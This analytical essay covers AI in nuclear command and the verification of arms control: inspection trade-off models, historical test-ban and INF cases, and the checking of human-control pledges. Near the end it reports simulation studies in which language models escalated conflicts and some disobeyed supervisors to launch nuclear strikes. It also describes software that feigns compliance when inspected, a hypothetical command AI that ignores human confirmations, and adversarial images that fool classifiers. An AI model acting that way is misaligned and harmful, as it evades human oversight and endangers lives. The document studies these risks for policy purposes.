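Horowitz offers a way to predict which governments would take such risks. The more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it should be to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. A state that expects to be able to retaliate after an attack can wait to see whether an alarm is false, while one that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has more reason to let software shorten or replace human decisions. Horowitz thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be especially tempted.

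Russia fits the theory poorly. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and should be fairly confident, yet it built Poseidon and has shown interest in uncrewed bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weak conventional forces, which could make it depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That may be right, but the theory becomes harder to test if conventional weakness can explain every risk that a well-armed state takes. The United States fits somewhat better. Its generals want AI in nuclear communications and planning but have also said that people will make launch decisions.

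Authoritarian leaders who distrust their own officers might use software to reduce the number of people who could refuse an order, even if their missiles were safe. Horowitz raises this possibility but does not claim to know how strong this motive is. An observer therefore cannot assume that Russia or China will avoid risky automation just because its arsenal is large.

If the argument is broadly right, an analyst can use a rival's visible hardware to make a better guess about its software. Silos, mobile launchers and submarines affect how confident a government can be of retaliating. China's new missile fields should, other things being equal, give Beijing less reason to automate a launch decision. But that depends on Beijing's own opinion of its forces, and Chinese leaders may believe that American sensors and missile defences are much better than they are.

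A state that fears a first strike has more reason to build a system that retaliates automatically than a state planning to strike first does, so such a system is evidence against a first-strike aim, even though it sounds aggressive. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is seeking a first strike. If such a rival is 10% likely to build the system and any other rival is 30% likely to, seeing it would lower the analyst's estimate to about 8%. The system would still be dangerous because it could launch by mistake, whatever its owner intended.

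A rival's confidence also depends on what other states do. Better tracking of Chinese launchers or a stronger American missile defence would give Beijing more reason to act quickly on a warning. American planners who worry about Chinese automation would therefore have to consider that their own satellites and interceptors may be one cause of it.

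## How much inspection to ask for, and how much a rival will accept

A government that cannot judge a rival's software from outside can ask to inspect it. The rival may refuse even if it is keeping its promises, because an inspector who comes to check one of them also sees the building, staff and other equipment, which can reveal where the rival is vulnerable. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off. As early as 1951, a CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites that report and argues that the trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control agreements.

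### A model of the trade-off

Their argument rests on a mathematical model of two governments in a dispute. One of them, the inspected state, could secretly build weapons. The other, the monitor, could respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* lets both sides arm and reaches similar results. Each round of the simpler version goes like this:

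1. The monitor either starts a conflict, meaning a war or an arms race, or offers to settle the dispute on certain terms.
2. The inspected state opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to try to arm. An attempt costs something and may fail.
4. The monitor may detect the attempt before the next round. Openness makes detection more likely, but it may also give the monitor information that would help it in a conflict.

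In a deal, the inspected state does not arm, and the monitor offers it better terms in return. The monitor withdraws those terms if it detects cheating, so the deal only deters cheating if detection is likely enough:

*δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and *G* is what the inspected state gains from success compared with what it would get if the monitor caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the reward the inspected state expects to lose by cheating. *S* is what the two governments save by avoiding conflict, and therefore the most the monitor can offer. The inspected state loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the monitor detects an unsuccessful attempt, which happens with probability *τ*. The factor *δ* is below one because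 both governments care somewhat less about the next round than about this one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the dispute is worth 1 in each round and that *δ* is 0.9, which makes the whole future worth 10. In a conflict the monitor would expect to get 5.6 and the inspected state 4, and the conflict would destroy the remaining 0.4, which is *S*. An attempt to arm costs 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success. Success would raise what the inspected state could expect from a conflict from 4 to 7, so *G* is 3:

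*0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.4 ≥ 0.17, so τ must be at least 41%*

If the monitor's satellites would catch only 20% of attempts, no deal is possible without some cooperation from the inspected state.

That cooperation has an upper limit. A monitor that has learned where the other side's weapons and command posts are may prefer attacking to keeping the deal. The inspected state can also break the deal openly, by expelling the inspectors and then arming. A deal has to be worth at least as much to each government as breaking it, and the two amounts together cannot exceed what there is to divide:

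*1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)*

*W(τ)* is what the monitor could expect from a conflict after getting enough access to detect cheating with probability *τ*. *N* is what the inspected state could expect from a conflict once it had armed (7 in the example), and *V* is what it would get without a deal (4). The 1 represents the current round, which the governments have already settled. With these numbers, *W* cannot exceed 5.81, so access can raise the monitor's original 5.6 by at most 0.21.

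How much inspection a rival can safely accept depends on how quickly its secrets leak. Suppose each extra ten percentage points in the chance of detection shifts 5% of the value of a conflict from the inspected state to the monitor. The inspected state can then safely allow up to a 62% chance of detection. The minimum needed for a deal also rises, to 45%, because a monitor that would do better in a conflict will offer less for compliance. Any level between 45% and 62% would support a deal.

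If every ten points shifts 0.15 instead, the maximum falls to 34% and the minimum rises to 57%. Any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating then reveals too much for the inspected state to accept, so the two governments make no deal, although both would be better off with one.

In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up further without becoming more vulnerable. Fear of cheating therefore isn't enough to explain why arms control is rare, but it does affect how much monitoring a deal needs. A limit of 100 warheads, for example, needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that may openly keep 100.

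Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes, for instance, that the monitor never mistakes compliance for cheating. Coe and Vaynman think a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because even a state that complied might be punished. Software inspections could well produce many false alarms, since a permitted program and a forbidden one may look almost the same. The model also assumes that each government knows how much inspection would harm the other, but real governments may badly misjudge this.

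### Three historical tests

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

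Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq resisted, but the claim about the war is much less certain because it depends on how Washington would have responded to a clean report. The case also contradicts the model's assumption that each side understands the other's risks.

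The years between the world wars offer a cleaner comparison, since the same governments were negotiating over several kinds of weapon at once. They limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Factories that built airliners could switch quickly to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked such a limit. Allied inspectors had already checked limits like these in defeated Germany, and even the French thought the inspections had worked.

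Britain resisted similar inspections at home because they would have shown how few weapons it had in reserve. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A competing explanation is that governments limited offensive weapons and spared defensive ones, but Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in the British and American records they searched.

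Coe and Vaynman compare a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers with the SALT I agreements of 1972. The United States demanded inspections for the freeze, and Moscow rejected the demand. In SALT I, the United States did without inspections, a change Coe and Vaynman credit to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more weight to changes in the rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so a limit on one was hard to check without inspecting the other. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and analysts could easily tell them apart. The satellites and the rockets changed during the same few years, so we can't tell from these two cases which mattered more.

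The 1987 INF treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, shows that negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage. American engineers therefore designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without opening the missile's canister. Soviet officials remained suspicious, and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreed size.

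The scanner fits the model well because it provided the necessary detection and revealed less information. But Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and disorganisation. Different people were now judging the same military risk, which suggests that the trade-off is partly a matter of opinion.

The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that does not show that the trade-off caused all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman also have to infer how severe the trade-off was from what officials wrote at the time, and an official who opposed a treaty for other reasons might have exaggerated the danger of spying. The cases are strong evidence that governments turn down inspections to protect unrelated secrets, but weaker evidence that this matters more than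 domestic politics.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe identify two properties that affect how hard a technology is to control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which is high for battleships and low for many drones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. In the model, low distinguishability raises the minimum level of monitoring, and high integration lowers the maximum because an inspector would see more that is unrelated to the agreement.

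They classified 24 technologies by both properties. Long-range missiles since 1970 are easy to distinguish and have few uses, and the superpowers managed to limit them. Plants that make nuclear fuel can look just like plants that make bomb material, but they are separate from the rest of a country's industry and forces, so many states have let international inspectors in. Warships and aircraft are easy to distinguish but have many uses, and governments have limited them either without inspectors or with strict rules about where inspectors could go.

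Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They place five technologies in it: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement on any of the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

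They expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, but this is a forecast, because their data cover only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They left out supporting technologies such as communications, partly because states have had little reason to limit them. Much of the AI in early warning and nuclear command is supporting technology, so the historical record is a weaker guide to it than to drones. The reasoning still seems sound, since most of the evidence of a program's purpose is in its code, and a government that uses similar code in many systems would be reluctant to show it.

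The hardware around AI is often easier to distinguish than the software. Applying the two properties to each separately suggests what a treaty could limit:

| Kind of system | Civilian software it resembles | What else an inspector might learn | Easiest thing to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Navigation for underwater vehicles and drones | How the weapon evades defences | Weapons or the submarines that carry them |
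| Early warning | Detection of wildfires and space launches | Blind spots and the alarm threshold | Very little, though notice of launches would reduce false alarms |
| Command | Network routing and planning tools | War plans and surviving lines of communication | Almost nothing |
| Counter-measures | Satellite control and image sorting | Sensor performance and reaction time | Interceptors, especially those on the ground |

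No civilian vehicle combines Poseidon's size with a nuclear warhead, and only a few submarines can carry the torpedo, so a limit on those submarines would need little inspection. Inspectors would need to see much more to verify a limit on how the torpedo chooses its route, and American submarine hunters would learn how to find it. Vaynman and Volpe classify military and civilian hypersonic vehicles as hard to tell apart but not widely used, which leaves some room for inspections.

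Missile defence gets harder to limit when it moves into orbit. Ground-based strategic defences are easy to recognise, and a 1972 treaty limited them without inspections. In space, a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also disable it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find a good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary disclosures could create an unacceptable risk. Golden Dome's space-based interceptors would raise the same problem, although outsiders could track their orbits.

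### AI as an inspector's tool

Better monitoring technology could ease the trade-off or make it worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) proposes testing whether a tool works without the other side's consent, whether its owner can prove to the inspected state what the tool does and does not collect, and whether the technology also helps states hide things.

AI speeds up searches of satellite images and intercepted signals, a form of monitoring that does not require the consent of the state being watched. An agreement that relies on such monitoring exposes only secrets that the rival could already collect. Vaynman therefore expects AI to make agreements without inspections easier to reach, though AI may fail unpredictably on unfamiliar data.

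A state that uses AI for monitoring would struggle to prove to its rival what the system can learn. Vaynman compares a human inspector with a fixed camera. The host can decide where the inspector goes and confiscate any notes, but cannot check what the inspector remembers. With a camera, both sides can agree in advance on its resolution and where it points. An AI system is closer to the human inspector, because the host cannot easily check what it can extract from an image. To demonstrate this, the system's owner would have to reveal how it works, and the owner's armed forces may use the same methods elsewhere. Even the owner may be unable to explain why a neural network gave a particular answer.

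The problem remains even if the inspectors bring only notebooks. A host used to have a fair idea of which details were sensitive. Now it has to consider what the inspectors' government might learn by using AI to combine a measurement that is harmless on its own with thousands of other records, including any it collects later. AI has improved greatly since Vaynman wrote, which should help satellite searches but also make this fear more reasonable.

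If AI helped a state hide secrets unrelated to the treaty, the state could admit inspectors more safely, but if AI helped it hide violations, the monitor would demand more access. Vaynman expects the second effect to be stronger. Researchers have put stickers on street signs that were designed to make an image classifier mistake the signs for other objects, and did. One American defence researcher suggested that the same trick could make a tank look like a delivery truck. A state could also submit fake images with its treaty declarations. Experts would probably catch them, but each fake would take time to expose and give the other side reason to check the genuine images too.

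Vaynman judges that, overall, AI makes arms control agreements less likely. Inspectors may therefore keep using cameras and their own eyes, because both sides know exactly what these can reveal. More ambitiously, rivals could build a simple AI tool together from scratch, so that neither has to trust the other's description of it. This has some precedent. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that joint experiments led American and Soviet officials to new conclusions about how well instruments could measure nuclear tests.

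Governments can also have an international body carry out the inspections and report only whether a state is complying. But both sides have to trust that body to keep their secrets, and the CIA's use of UN inspections in Iraq to spy gives them strong reason to doubt that it would.

### How much a few inspections can find

Inspectors can usually visit only a small share of the places where a violation might be. If there are *N* sites, *d* of them break the rules and the inspectors choose *n* at random, the chance of visiting at least one violating site is:

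*P = 1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)*

*C(N, n)* is the number of different ways to choose *n* sites from *N*. For 100 sites, the formula gives these results:

| Random inspections | One violating site | Five violating sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 37 | 37% | 91% |

A few inspections are therefore much better at exposing widespread cheating than at exposing a single hidden site. Even a 31% chance may deter a government that would lose a lot if caught. If the same five sites kept breaking the rules for five years, seven inspections a year would have about an 84% chance of reaching at least one of them.

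Software weakens both of these advantages. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. If they missed half the violations at the sites they visited, seven inspections would have only a 16% chance of exposing at least one of the five violators. Because operators can swap programs between visits, five years of inspections might add very little.

#### Three or seven

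In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would need. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of some suspicious events. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union offered three inspections in 1960, when the United States wanted 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies".

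Khrushchev again accepted the idea of inspections in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The United States lowered its demand to ten inspections and then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time, but Moscow would not accept more than three.

There was little numerical basis for choosing between three inspections and seven. If five of 100 doubtful events in a year were secret tests, going from three random visits to seven would have raised the chance of finding at least one test from 14% to 31%. Inspectors could have done better by going to the most suspicious events first, but a ban would not suddenly have become safe at either number of visits. The Kennedy administration was itself divided over how many inspections it needed, according to the State Department's *Summary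 of Print Volume VII*.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer. The State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records that the American and British negotiators saw no use in arguing and said they would accept a ban without inspection on tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow. It also let the United States and the Soviet Union go on testing underground.

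#### Who decides what is adequate

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this dispute to introduce an argument by Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification. In her view, "adequate" verification is a political choice. Scientists can estimate how large a hidden test an instrument would miss, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept.

Opponents of an agreement can exploit the gap. For example, a state could muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. The method was real, but its success would depend on the geology, the construction of the cavity and any other signs the work might leave. Critics of a test ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

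Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is such an obstacle only because of the trade-off. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, governments could accept enough of them to satisfy the most suspicious politician. This is persuasive if that politician wants reassurance, but some politicians want to prevent an agreement. The appendix notes that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. More monitoring would not have satisfied the people who made those proposals.

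The two accounts are more compatible than this exchange suggests. In the model, a deal needs detection of at least 45% under one set of assumptions, but that minimum changes with how much a state would gain by cheating and how likely the cheating is to succeed. Officials have to estimate both, and a hawk and a dove will estimate them differently.

### When each problem makes the next one worse

Daley argues that with AI these difficulties form a loop. The example in *Proving the Negative* is a possible agreement in which the United States and China would tell each other before training any very large AI model. It would work like this:

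1. Each side fears what the other could infer from monitoring data, so it restricts what it shares.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether the other side is complying.
3. Domestic opponents point to the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which strengthens the original fear.

Advances in AI can make it harder for rivals to agree on inspections. Better analysis helps the monitor spot violations, but it also lets the monitor learn more from any data it receives, so the inspected state shares less.

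The loop would probably be worse for nuclear software than for Daley's example of a large data centre, which is at least a visible industrial site that uses a lot of electricity. An inspector checking a nuclear command program would be examining one of the host's most closely guarded systems, and might find little evidence outside it to support a judgement.

Daley gives reasons to expect a loop but does not measure its strength. Each step has happened before in arms control, but the process has also worked in reverse. The INF scanner revealed less than a visiting inspector would have, which made monitoring more acceptable and helped produce a treaty. Whether AI inspections would follow that example depends largely on whether engineers can build an equally limited tool for inspecting software.

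Daley calls the necessary property filterability. The monitoring system would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, are one way to attempt this. Daley acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such a system would withstand a determined government. The system also could not stop that government from combining the answer with intelligence from other sources.

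Joint testing could make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical doubt whenever an agreement seems close. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the comprehensive test ban's verification system. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests that could begin unofficially. The tests would measure what a monitoring system detects and what it leaks. Independent teams would also try to defeat the system under conditions agreed in advance, and publish how uncertain their results were.

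Governments can also ask for less. Daley's example requires only a warning before a large training run and does not limit what either side may build. A missed violation would do less harm than under a strict cap, so the parties might accept more doubt about compliance. But a country that expected a lasting and decisive lead in AI would have little reason to warn its rival.

Some agreements need hardly any monitoring beyond what states already do. Vaynman suggests designing limits around what satellites and other public sources can show. For AI-enabled nuclear forces, that would mean limits on, for example, ground-based interceptors or the submarines that carry Poseidon. Such a treaty would not restrict the software, so a country could make its permitted weapons more capable without violating it. The treaty could still cap the damage the software might do.

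Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what governments do with a technology when it is too hard to inspect. Two governments might agree, for instance, to keep their submarine-hunting drones out of certain waters near each other's missile submarine bases. Neither would need to see the other's code, because each could watch for intruders. But a government could respond only after a violation, which may be acceptable when a drone strays into forbidden waters but not when a computer launches a nuclear weapon.

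## Checking promises of human control, and what can stand in for a check

Many governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and their rivals would want to check those promises before a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and similar ones by India and Pakistan. It reports that these governments have not agreed on definitions and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

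### What governments have promised

The American promise began as a minor addition to the 2022 nuclear review. In January 2021, a US commission on AI recommended that leading states affirm that only people can authorise nuclear use. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the commission and the White House, suggested a similar statement to colleagues that summer. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, he recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea "weird", and that it was included almost because they had bigger things to worry about.

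In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That October, the United States made almost the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review about the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

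After about two more years of American effort to get a statement from China, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, a senior White House arms control official at the time, told ChinaTalk that this was "less expansive" than the American text. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, but he considers it a win that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting.

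The main texts differ in what they put under human control:

| Text | What people must control | Does it cover software that informs the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
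| US defence law for fiscal 2025 | "Execution" of the president's decisions | No |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons", in which human judgment has a "decisive role" | Unclear |
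| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, but less precisely than in 2022 |

Suppose a warning computer classifies a group of radar echoes as a missile attack, nobody checks the result, and the president has a few minutes to respond. This arrangement satisfies the Biden–Xi sentence because the president still makes the decision. But it probably breaks the 2022 promise, because identifying an attack is surely critical to informing a decision to retaliate. The same goes for software that chooses which strike options the president sees.

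Nobody has defined "critical", so each government can decide which steps need a person. McGuire, who helped start the American policy, says that reading it as a ban on AI in nuclear command is "profoundly wrong". McGuire thinks AI belongs throughout the system, as long as the president gives the launch order, and that it will greatly help early warning.

The American wording also changed in May 2026. The earlier text required a person for all critical actions, while the new one promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. Read literally, one analyst somewhere in the process might be enough to meet the new promise. The Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation, and the change may be only editing, but suspicious Russian or Chinese officials would notice it.

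The word "decision" allows a lot of automation. Vaddi imagines a president approving a single option for destroying China's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region then find and hit their targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way now. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, would satisfy the Biden–Xi sentence as the system is usually described, because leaders switched it on and an officer in a bunker completed the launch. A fully automatic version might also satisfy it, if switching the system on counts as the decision. Only the American texts mention ending nuclear use, which matters for a weapon like Poseidon that may have no recall link.

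Russia has been the most reluctant of the three to accept common wording. In December 2024 it told the UN that human control over weapons with AI was "an important constraint", but rejected terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" because international law does not define them. The complaint is fair, but Russia's own phrase, a "decisive role" for human judgment, is no clearer.

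#### Votes at the United Nations

On 31 October 2025 the United States, Britain and France repeated their 2022 promise while explaining why they had voted against a UN resolution on the same subject. France, speaking for all three in its *Explanation of vote* (2025), objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The General Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Russia and North Korea also voted against it, according to the United Nations, but China did not.

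The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control of nuclear command systems, but such resolutions do not bind states. It also urges nuclear powers to publish their policies and voluntarily tell other governments how they carry them out. None of the other texts in the table comes as close to verification.

The American position on verification is unclear. In the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), a US diplomat predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements but rejected international control of AI. Four days later, the United States voted against creating a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), it cited the expense but said it shared the goal of stronger verification.

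The 2026 NPT conference achieved less. Proposals for human control of nuclear command at first had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). InDepthNews reports that Russia alone opposed the language in earlier drafts and that the final draft left it out. The conference then failed to agree on any outcome document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the conference's president blamed several disputes, above all one over Iran, so AI was not the main obstacle.

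The newest promise is the broadest and the vaguest. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the deal in several ways, including one that covered "any military decisions" and another that covered only the launch of a "major military operation". These descriptions are the American account of the deal. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

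### Why the promise is hard to check

A government could technically keep a promise of human control and still leave the decision to a machine. In American usage, a person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the person can stop the system but need not approve its actions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that people who defer too much to a machine can slide from the first role into the second. An inspector would not see this change, because the same person would still be at the same screen.

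Records of past approvals would not prove that an operator checks the machine's recommendations carefully either. Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time and an operator reviews 200 of its recommendations. A careless operator will approve all 200. A careful one who catches every mistake will reject two on average, but has a 13% chance of approving all 200 too, because the machine may not make any mistakes. A more accurate machine would make the two operators even harder to tell apart.

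Inspecting the software would not prove that a state is keeping its promise of human control, because the state could replace the software afterwards or install a program that appears compliant whenever it detects an inspection. Inspections would also expose a state's most secret systems, including how its leaders would communicate after an attack. Vaddi points out that even how a rival uses AI in its armed forces is a well-kept secret.

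#### Measurements that both sides accept

Unlike software inspectors, nuclear inspectors can take measurements that any trained expert could repeat and compare with an agreed standard. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory give the example of the neutron detector that inspectors used under the INF treaty. It could distinguish the SS-20 missile from the similar-looking SS-25 because their different arrangements of warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons.

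Fujimoto and Benz argue that nothing comparable exists for AI, because no method can reliably detect a harmful decision before the system makes it. The nearest candidate is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to break a neural network into parts that people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz think it is too immature to produce evidence that AI experts in general would accept, let alone experts from two rival governments.

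The contrast is real, but part of it is between checking objects and checking behaviour. Neutron detectors could identify a missile but could not show who was able to launch it. Perimeter predates modern AI, and no inspector ever measured how much human control it had. Machine learning widens this old gap in verification, because even a system's owner may not be able to predict what it will do.

Fujimoto and Benz propose research in three areas. The first is verification, where they want rivals to define forbidden capabilities and agree which parts of a system to share, using methods that protect secrets. They also want safeguards that resist tampering, and studies of whether computing power predicts risk better for military AI than for AI in general. The second area is how adversaries and their AI systems could cooperate, which researchers could study by simulating negotiations, for example.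 The third is when people lose real influence over a system, and how to spot the decline early.

The work on lost influence is the most relevant to promises of human control. If an armed force recorded how often its operators overruled a machine in realistic drills, a steady fall over several years could be a warning, even if nobody had changed the rules. Fujimoto and Benz do not test these proposals, however. They also acknowledge a discouraging precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of talks. Biology, like AI, involves private companies, widely available skills and research with both civilian and military uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

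### What inspectors could examine

Written procedures would be the easiest thing to show. A launch manual would show inspectors at which steps a person has to act and whether that person may refuse. It would also reveal the chain of command, the time each step takes and perhaps the backup lines of communication, which would help an attacker cut leaders off from their forces. A host could hide those details and show only the steps that need a person. But people don't always follow manuals. By Fujimoto and Benz's account, Stanislav Petrov departed from procedure when he dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983, so an inspector who had read his instructions would have predicted a different report.

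Staffing and training would show more about what people do. A sharp cut in watch officers would suggest that software had taken over some of their work. Training records could show whether operators practise overruling the machine. The best evidence would come from drills with deliberate errors. If examiners slipped 20 false alarms into a drill, an operator who normally catches four in five would almost never approve all 20, while a careless one would. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the Pentagon test its own operators in near-real conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. A rival who watched such drills would learn which errors get past operators, and might identify officers to bribe or blackmail.

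In a demonstration, the host could simulate an attack and have an officer refuse to pass on the order. Inspectors would learn that this version of the system stops when a person refuses. A physical switch would be more convincing than software, because an engineer can trace the wires and confirm that no signal gets through until somebody turns a key. But the host might have another circuit elsewhere, or install different software the next day. The switch would also show only that a person takes part in carrying out the order, not how much a machine shaped the order. The demonstration would also expose screens, response times and the layout of a command post to the inspectors.

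Tamper-evident logs could make the record of human decisions harder to falsify. Each entry includes a short code that a computer calculates from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry also changes every later code. The host could send its rival the latest code each day. The rival could not read the log from the code, but if the host showed it some entries after an incident, the rival could tell whether anybody had rewritten them.

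However, inspectors cannot tell from a log whether its entries were true when the system made them, or whether the host has another system that keeps no log. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI command system that displays orderly records of an ally's confirmations but ignores the confirmations and recommends a first strike. Opening the log to inspectors would also reveal how often the host's warning system raises an alarm and how quickly its officers respond.

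Joint testing would show how systems and operators handle particular situations. The two sides might agree on scenarios such as an unannounced space launch, a faulty radar or two sensors that contradict each other, and compare how often each side's operators stopped a false alarm. Even if both sides were honest, a system that passed 300 scenarios without a mistake would let testers be only about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 100 similar cases, which is a poor guarantee for nuclear warning.

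Rare failures matter because language models have produced them in simulations. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. These models are now old, and playing a head of state is very different from sorting radar signals. But a short series of tests could easily have missed the worst behaviour. A joint test thorough enough to find it would also show each side which situations confuse the other's system, so the two sides might have to test a jointly built stand-in instead.

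Disclosing the software itself would give inspectors the most information, but it would also expose the most secrets. They could search the code for a path that leads from an alarm to a launch order without a person. They could run their own tests with the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, though they could not predict the model's future behaviour by reading those numbers. The training data would show which kinds of attack and false alarm the model had seen, but also what the owner's spies and sensors had recorded. A rival with the weights could privately try millions of altered signals until it found one that would hide a real attack from the model. Inspectors would still need evidence that the disclosed program was the one in use.

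Drills with deliberate errors look like the best compromise, because they test whether a person would stop the machine and do not require the host to reveal its code. But a host could send its most sceptical officers to the drill.

### A limit on accidents instead

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think governments should promise a result rather than a procedure. They propose keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below a fixed level, such as one in ten million a year, with whatever combination of people and machines achieves it. The idea comes from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the American regulator set a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

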